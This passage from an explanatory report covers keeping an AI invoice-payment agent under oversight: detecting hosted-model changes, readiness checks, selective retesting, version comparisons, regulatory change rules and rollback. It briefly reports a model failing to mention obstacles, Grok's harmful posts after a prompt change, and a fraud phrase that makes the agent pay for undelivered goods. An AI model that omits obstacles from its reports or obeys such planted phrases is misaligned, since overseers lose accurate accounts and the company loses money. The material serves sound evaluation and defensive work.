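Other methods look for any change in a hosted model, whether or not it affects the customer's work. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the model the letter "x" and ask for one token, together with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate, so the method averages them over several requests in each of the two periods being compared. It then pools the results from both periods and splits them at random many times. If random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the one between the periods, the model has probably changed.

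In laboratory tests, the method often detected very small changes, in some cases one extra training step. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 hosted endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter return the probabilities the method needs.

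*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. For most inputs, a model at temperature zero returns the same first token every time. For a few inputs, two tokens are almost tied, and the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two still appears. To find such inputs, the researchers send random ones three times each and keep those whose first token varies. They tested the method on 131 endpoints. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

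Both methods compare the model with an earlier baseline. The company should collect this baseline while the evaluator tests the agent, because a baseline collected in January can't show whether the model changed in December. An alarm doesn't show whether a change matters, since new hardware can trigger one. The company can run one of these cheap methods often and replay the saved invoices whenever it raises an alarm.

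### Providers that serve a different model

A provider can also serve a cheaper model than the one it bills for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found significant differences in performance between official services and "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to well-known models. It cautions that an unstable service can behave differently even if the provider hasn't substituted another model.

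*KBF* (2026) offers a promising test for cases where the official service is available for comparison. The test uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. In an experiment with 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 17%. The test can't detect changes made by the official provider itself.

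A reseller might send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks for this by running the genuine model locally and measuring how unlikely it would be to give each answer. The method adjusts for differences that affect all answers, such as an undocumented temperature setting, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered 10% of requests, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, with ordinary user requests, it never detected the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. The method needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use it to check Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

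*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may recognise test queries and send them to the genuine model. Saved invoices that look like ordinary work are harder to recognise as tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) discusses secure hardware that could prove which model ran, but providers would have to adopt it. For now, the invoice company's simplest protection is to buy from the developer or one of its official cloud partners.

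### Periodic readiness checks

An agent can match its manifest exactly and still not work, for example because a password has expired. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, propose regular checks for such failures, mainly in agents built by staff without engineering training. Nobody in the legal department of a large aerospace company could answer when asked how anyone would notice if one of these agents stopped working correctly.

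Their "readiness contract" lists the minimum conditions for treating an agent as operational. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, they suggest five:

- the documents and their index are reachable
- sample queries return current, relevant material
- the tools run and return the expected fields
- the output has the required structure
- the agent has a valid owner and someone to whom problems can go

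The five conditions cover less than a sign-off requires, because an agent could meet them all and still extract the wrong number. Software repeats the checks on a schedule and after changes such as a model update. If an unimportant agent fails a check, its owner may just get a message. If people rely on the agent for regular work, the failure should also alert an administrator and may restrict the agent's use.

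Levy and Berger built a prototype in which a language model reviews the evidence about an agent. Its conclusions were consistent with the expected ones in six scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected conclusions, and they did not measure missed failures or false alarms. The reviewing model can also change without notice, so simple scripts are better wherever they can do the job. The prototype's most useful feature is reporting "unknown" when evidence is missing. For payments, the company should treat "unknown" as a failure.

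The invoice company could combine these methods in one schedule. The frequencies are engineering judgements.

| Check | When | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest hash and sign-off dates | At release and before every payment | The payment server refuses the payment |
| Description of the outside tax register | At the start of each invoice | The invoice goes to a clerk |
| Saved tax numbers with known answers | Daily | Invoices that need the register go to a clerk |
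| Inputs on which the model's answers are almost tied | Daily | The company replays the saved invoices |
| 40 saved invoices | Weekly, and after any alarm about the model | The agent stops paying, and new invoices wait for staff |
| Passwords, owner and recipient of alerts | Weekly | The head of accounts payable gets an alert, and an expired password blocks the tool |

The clerks can't take over all the agent's work when it stops. The sign-off allows the agent 200 invoices a day but limits the two clerks to 160 approvals between them, and they already use some of those for larger payments. If the company raised their limit for the day, the catch rate the evaluator measured would no longer apply. It is safer to let some invoices wait, or to return them to the staff who already pay the other half by hand.

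## Deciding what to retest after a change

The invoice agent's sign-off ends early if its model, prompt, harness, tools, permissions or safeguards change. Suppose the supplier releases a new version of the model in mid-December and the company wants to use it. The existing sign-off doesn't cover the new version, but much of the evidence for that sign-off may still apply. The evaluator has to decide which tests to repeat before the finance director can sign again.

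### Ending the permission but keeping the evidence

The simplest rule is to discard all earlier test results after any change and rerun every test. This avoids the risk of misjudging which tests a change affects. The autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose comes close to this rule, since the developer would have to apply again after a change.

The drawback of repeating every test after every change is the time it takes. The test of the clerks with planted errors runs for four weeks and the sign-off is valid for 30 days, so the agent would spend about as long in testing as at work. The builder would also have a reason to postpone useful fixes, or to combine many of them in one release, which would make it hard to trace the effect of each.

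Srivastava proposes voiding only the evidence that a change affects. A new model doesn't alter how the payment server checks account numbers, for example, so the 60 forced payments that the server refused are still good evidence about the server.

The company can combine the two rules by treating the permission and the evidence separately. The permission ends at any change to the manifest, but the evidence for each claim remains valid unless the change affects it. The finance director then issues a new sign-off, based on old and new results, that lists the tests the evaluator did not repeat. The evaluator can still misjudge which tests to skip, but the director sees that choice before the agent runs.

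### Recomputing, rescoring or running again

In READY, Chatrath and colleagues match the work to the kind of change.

When only the deployment assumptions change, such as the target reliability or the reviewers' success rate, the evaluator recomputes the result from the existing records. Suppose a new trial shows that training has raised the clerk's success rate from 82% to 88%. If the agent still handles 80% of invoices alone and gets 98% of those right, the combined rate rises from 94.8% to 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 96.0%. The evaluator doesn't need to run the agent again, because the clerk starts work on an invoice only after the agent has finished.

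If the scoring rule changes, the evaluator can rescore the saved trajectories, provided they contain everything the new rule needs. In the earlier example of 500 test invoices, requiring a supplier lookup before payment raised the number of failures from 7 to 11, and a script could find the extra four in the logs. But if a new rule required the agent to have read the delivery note, and the logs recorded only that it opened the file, the evaluator would have to run those cases again.

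After a material change to the agent, harness, tools, environment or population of cases, the evaluator runs the agent again and treats the result as a new evaluation. A change in the population is easy to overlook because the manifest stays the same. For example, if a company that uses an agent to process invoices starts buying from Polish suppliers, the agent hasn't changed, but the old test invoices no longer represent the ones it handles.

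The rule about recomputing when assumptions change has a gap. A new reliability target can lead to a new confidence cut-off and so change which invoices go to the clerk. READY otherwise requires new held-out cases when the cut-off changes, but under this rule a company could try ten targets on the same cases and keep the one with the best result. It is safer to recompute only when the cut-off stays the same, and to test a new cut-off on new cases.

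### R-BED's dependency table

READY repeats the whole test after any material change to the agent. R-BED is more selective. Srivastava's register lists the components each piece of evidence depends on and marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. A change report names the component and the size of the change, and a table gives the default response.

| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
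|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the evidence can support the existing permission until a stated deadline, but nobody may use it for a new decision, such as giving the agent more authority, until the evaluator has repeated the test. "Invalid" means that the evidence no longer supports its claim, and the claim goes back to unresolved. If the permission relies on evidence marked "retest" or "invalid", the approver has to review the permission.

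The invoice company's sign-off is stricter than this because it ends as soon as the model changes. That causes little disruption during a planned update, since the old version can keep working while the evaluator tests the new one. The retest deadline is more useful when a change has already happened, for instance when a replay check shows that the supplier has altered a hosted model.

For a change of model, the company's evidence might divide as follows.

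| Evidence | Dependency on the model | After a minor update | After a major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 773 test invoices | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| 60 outages of the supplier lookup | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| 60 planted errors shown to the clerks | Relevant | Review | Retest |
| Forced payments and the code check on the payment server | None | No effect | No effect |
| Forced messages to the mail server's hold | None | No effect | No effect |

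After a minor update, the evaluator would repeat 833 runs and review the clerk test, which might take a week. After a major change, the evaluator would also need to repeat the four-week clerk test, because a new model may make different errors or explain them more convincingly. The tests of the payment and mail servers remain valid in both cases because those servers apply fixed rules outside the model.

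Srivastava calls the table an illustrative default. He applies it to four changes to his invented refund agent, but he chose the dependencies to reproduce results he had already published. The example therefore shows that the rules give definite answers, but not whether a real team would list its dependencies correctly.

### Where the table can go wrong

The most obvious weakness is that a person has to declare the dependencies. Suppose the evaluator records that the clerk test depends on the approval screen but forgets the model. The table would then mark the clerk test as unaffected by any model update, even if the new model's explanations persuade the clerks to approve more errors. Srivastava's rule about empty lists doesn't help, because the list isn't empty. One precaution is to repeat a few randomly chosen tests that the table marks as unaffected. If one gives a clearly different result,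 the declarations are probably wrong.

A person also has to judge how big a change is, and the number of edited lines is a poor guide. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, published antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Its developer, xAI, explained a few days later that the language model had not changed, but an update to code upstream of the bot had added outdated instructions to the text the model received. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI blamed a few lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. The update was active for about 16 hours.

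This is xAI's own explanation of an embarrassing failure, but removing lines one at a time is a reasonable way to find a cause. By length, the added text would count as a patch, which under the default table doesn't affect evidence for which the prompt is merely relevant. The change was also in code, so evidence that listed only the model and the prompt file would have looked unaffected.

The invoice company can guard against this by saving the full text the model receives for a few fixed invoices and comparing it before and after each release. If anything other than dates and reference numbers differs, the evaluator should treat the change as at least minor, however short it is. Supplier version numbers aren't a reliable guide to the size of a change either. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did, despite the small difference in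 version number. A company should treat a new model version as a major change until its own tests suggest otherwise.

Twenty patches to the prompt could each require no retest under the table, yet together produce a prompt that nobody has tested. The company therefore needs to limit cumulative change here too, for example by retesting after five patches or once a tenth of the prompt differs from the tested version.

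Changing one component can also affect others. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. A "high risk" rating now describes a different group of patients, so the alarms may become less accurate even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed.

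An invoice agent has similar links between its parts. For example, a new model might send different invoices to the clerks, who would then handle a different mix of cases from the one on which the evaluator measured them. The best precaution is to run a set of complete cases through the whole agent after every change, whatever the table shows. If two components change together, the evaluator should test them together, since the best harness for one model can be a poor one for another.

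### Comparing the old and new versions

For the model update, the evaluator runs both versions on the same 400 invoices, some ordinary and some difficult. A case fails if the agent doesn't settle the invoice correctly or if it sends an ordinary invoice to the clerk. The limit on wrong payments has its own threshold, so it needs a separate test on new invoices.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
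|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 368 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 16 |

The success rate falls from 95% (380 of 400) to 93% (372 of 400). Only the 16 invoices on which the versions differ provide information about the change.

McNemar's test is a common way to analyse such results. If the update made the agent neither better nor worse, each of the 16 changed cases would be equally likely to be a new success or a new failure. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would then be 7.7% (*p* = 0.077), which is not significant by the usual 5% standard. If the evaluator had decided beforehand to look only for a decline, the figure would be 3.8%, which is significant.

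A more useful question is how large the drop could be. If *b* cases newly fail, *c* newly succeed and *n* is the total, an approximate one-sided 95% upper bound is

drop = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

upper bound = drop + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

The drop is 8/400, or 2 points, and the bound is 2 + 1.64, or about 3.6 points. Suppose the company had decided before the test to accept a drop of up to 3 points. At 1,000 invoices a week, that would mean up to 30 more for staff to sort out. The bound is above 3 points, so the evaluator has not shown that the update stays within the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, meaning a test of whether the new version is at most a stated amount worse than the old one.

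A non-inferiority test is the right choice because the company needs evidence that the update is acceptable. McNemar's test assumes that nothing has changed, and a sample too small to detect a change will not reject that assumption. The table adds a smaller and a larger sample to show the difference.

| Invoices | Newly fail | Newly succeed | McNemar's *p* | Estimated drop | Upper bound | Shown to be within 3 points? |
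|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 7.5 points | about 14 points | No |
| 400 | 12 | 4 | 0.077 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points | No |
| 10,000 | 230 | 170 | 0.003 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | Yes |

Although the formula is rough for the smallest test, a company that approved updates whenever it found no significant decline would clearly accept the first result, where the agent may have become much worse, and reject the last, where the decline is real but small. It could also make approval easier by testing less. With a margin, a company that tests too little can't approve the update.

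Testing both versions on the same invoices makes the comparison more precise, because both handle the same easy and difficult cases. With two separate samples of 400 invoices and the same success rates, the bound would be about 4.8 points.

The test on the 400 invoices was inconclusive, and the company can keep the old version while it decides. It could run a larger test on new invoices. If the true drop is 2 points and the versions differ on 4% of invoices, about 2,400 cases would give an 80% chance of showing that the drop is below 3 points. If the new version is no worse, about 275 cases would give the same chance. The builder could also adjust the prompt to the new model, but that creates another configuration, which needs new cases.

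Someone should read all 16 changed trajectories before deciding, which takes a few hours. The same figures could reflect twelve needless handovers to the clerk, which would be a nuisance, or twelve attempts to pay the wrong supplier, which would be a reason to reject the update. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. To check, the evaluator can run the old version twice on the same invoices and count how often the results differ.

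A margin can also hide a gradual decline. If each update may be up to 3 points worse than the one before, the score could fall 15 points over five updates without any of them failing a test. The company should compare each new version with the one it first signed off, and also keep its absolute thresholds. If that first version is no longer available, the evaluator can use the version's saved results on the same invoices.

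### Changes approved in advance

Some changes are predictable enough for an approver to decide on them before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that use AI. The maker includes a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then make the planned modifications without a new submission for each one.

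The FDA first issued this guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). It applies to the FDA's three main review routes for devices, which range from the route for devices similar to an existing product to the one for devices that need the fullest review. FDA guidance is a recommendation and doesn't bind device makers as a regulation would.

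The invoice company could write a similar plan for model updates.

| Part of the plan | For a new version of the agent's model |
|---|---|
| Planned change | The next dated version from the same supplier, with the same prompt, tools and permissions |
| Method | At most 3 wrong payments in 773 new invoices; no mishandled outage in 60; a drop of less than 3 points in the paired comparison; tests by internal audit |
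| Impact | Possibly more work for staff and different errors for the clerks to catch, so a limit of 50 invoices a day until internal audit has repeated the clerk test |

The finance director signs the plan once. When an update meets every condition, internal audit adds the new manifest's hash to the sign-off, and the payment server accepts it. The update in the example would not qualify, because the bound on its drop is 3.6 points.

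The plan should not cover new tools, higher payment limits or permission to send emails, because these would give the agent more authority and the director should decide on each one separately. It also has to be specific. If it allowed "any improvement that passes our tests", the director would be approving changes nobody had thought about. Even a precise plan can miss effects on other systems, as the hospital example shows.

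### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU AI Act also separates planned from unplanned changes. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user continues to use it (European Commission, *Article 43*).

According to CERRE, Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers more broadly to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

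Article 43(4) also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after release (full text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*). A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that the FDA reviews each plan itself, whereas the provider carries out the initial assessment for most high-risk uses on the EU's list. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment, which affects who later has to reassess a changed system. A provider could therefore describe a very wide range of changes in advance without an outside body checking whether that was reasonable.

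Suppose the invoice company also buys a high-risk system, an agent that ranks job applicants. CERRE considers several changes to a similar tool.

| Change | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The company also uses the tool to decide on promotions, with new staff data and video analysis | Probably substantial |
| It uses the tool for all its jobs, not just entry-level ones | Unclear |
| It retrains the tool on the latest year's applications | Unclear, because performance may shift between groups |
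| It lowers the score needed for the shortlist | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code and training data stay the same |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends on whether the initial assessment foresaw it |

A company that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties, so customers need to know which changes count as substantial. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this question. CERRE suggests that they include examples of changes that are substantial and changes that are not, as existing guidance on medical software does.

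Under EU law, too, a modification that requires a new assessment ends the approval as a whole, but the earlier evidence still counts for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. CERRE cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on those aspects.

In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry federation. The company can probably borrow the Act's distinctions for the invoice agent without having to follow them.

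### Frequent updates and retired models

*Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) reports that seven technology leaders include model changes among the AI challenges they expect in 2027. The staff time needed for retesting depends on how often a company updates. If a supplier releases a new version every six weeks, or about nine a year, and a full test takes 30 days of staff time, testing every version would take 270 days, more than one employee works in a year. If a selective retest takes eight days, the total falls to 72 days.

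The company can also skip model versions. The old model doesn't become worse when a new one appears, and the agent may gain little from an upgrade. Good reasons to update include a known fault in the old model, a large saving, and a new ability that the job needs. If nothing has changed when the sign-off expires, the director needs to make a new decision, but the evaluator doesn't need to repeat tests that are still recent enough. In Srivastava's scheme, someone reviews evidence when its validity period ends or when a component it depends on changes, whichever comes first.

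The company can't skip an update when the supplier withdraws the old model. Suppose it gets 60 days' notice. Testing the replacement takes a week and the clerk test takes four. If the builder then needs two weeks to fix a fault and the evaluator needs another week to retest, the work takes eight of the eight and a half weeks available. The evaluator should therefore start as soon as the notice arrives. Once the old model is withdrawn, the evaluator can't run the paired comparison unless the company has saved that model's results.

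If the replacement isn't ready on the last day, the agent has to stop, because the supplier's deadline doesn't make an untested model any safer. The company needs enough staff to pay the invoices by hand for a while. It could also keep a second model tested and signed off, or run an open model on its own servers, which no supplier can withdraw. Both options cost money even when no model is being withdrawn, so they make sense mainly for work that can't wait.

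### Emergency fixes

Sometimes a company has to change an agent before it can test the change. Suppose fraudsters discover on a Saturday that a phrase makes the agent pay invoices for goods that never arrived. The safest response is to stop the agent, and anyone on duty should be allowed to do that. The next safest is to restrict it, for example by lowering its payment limit from 1,000 to 200 euros.

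Even a restriction changes the manifest, so the payment server would refuse every payment until someone signed the new configuration. The finance director can avoid this by signing one or two reduced configurations in advance; the others should wait. The ones signed in advance need tests too, since a lower limit sends more invoices to the clerks, who can decide on only 160 a day.

An edit to the prompt is riskier, because it may stop the known attack but cause a new fault. Srivastava treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence. A builder who adds "never pay without a delivery note" is claiming that the agent will follow the instruction and will still pay for services, which have no delivery note. Before release, the evaluator should at least repeat the attack with varied wording and run the 40 saved invoices. The director can then approve the fix as an exception,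 with a reason, a low daily limit and an expiry date a few days away. The evaluator runs the remaining tests before the exception expires.

When the possible harm is severe or irreversible, Srivastava requires someone outside the team that made the fix to verify it. He also considers that an organization has learned from an incident only when the incident has changed the evaluation. The company should therefore add the fraudsters' phrase and its variations to the tests for all later versions.

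### Returning to an earlier configuration

When a new version causes trouble, the company may be able to return to one it has already tested. This is often quicker and safer than writing a fix, but the old version must be permitted as well as available. The invoice agent's first sign-off ends when the model changes, so the company would need another signature to go back. The sign-off for the new version should therefore name the old configuration as an approved fallback, with its own expiry date.

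Before switching back, someone should check the following:

- The supplier still offers the old model.
- The old prompt and tools still work with the current records, passwords and outside services.
- The new version didn't correct a security flaw that would now return.
- The old version doesn't have the fault that caused the trouble.
- Staff know which invoices the new version has started but not finished.

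Unfinished invoices need particular care in a rollback, because the new version may have sent a payment without recording it, and the old version might then pay the same invoice again. A rollback also doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong supplier.

The company should practise a rollback before it needs one. The builder restores the old configuration in the test system, compares its hash with the signed manifest, and runs the 40 saved invoices. If a real rollback took a whole working day, the faulty version could pay out up to 60,000 euros in that time, so staff should stop the agent before restoring the old version.
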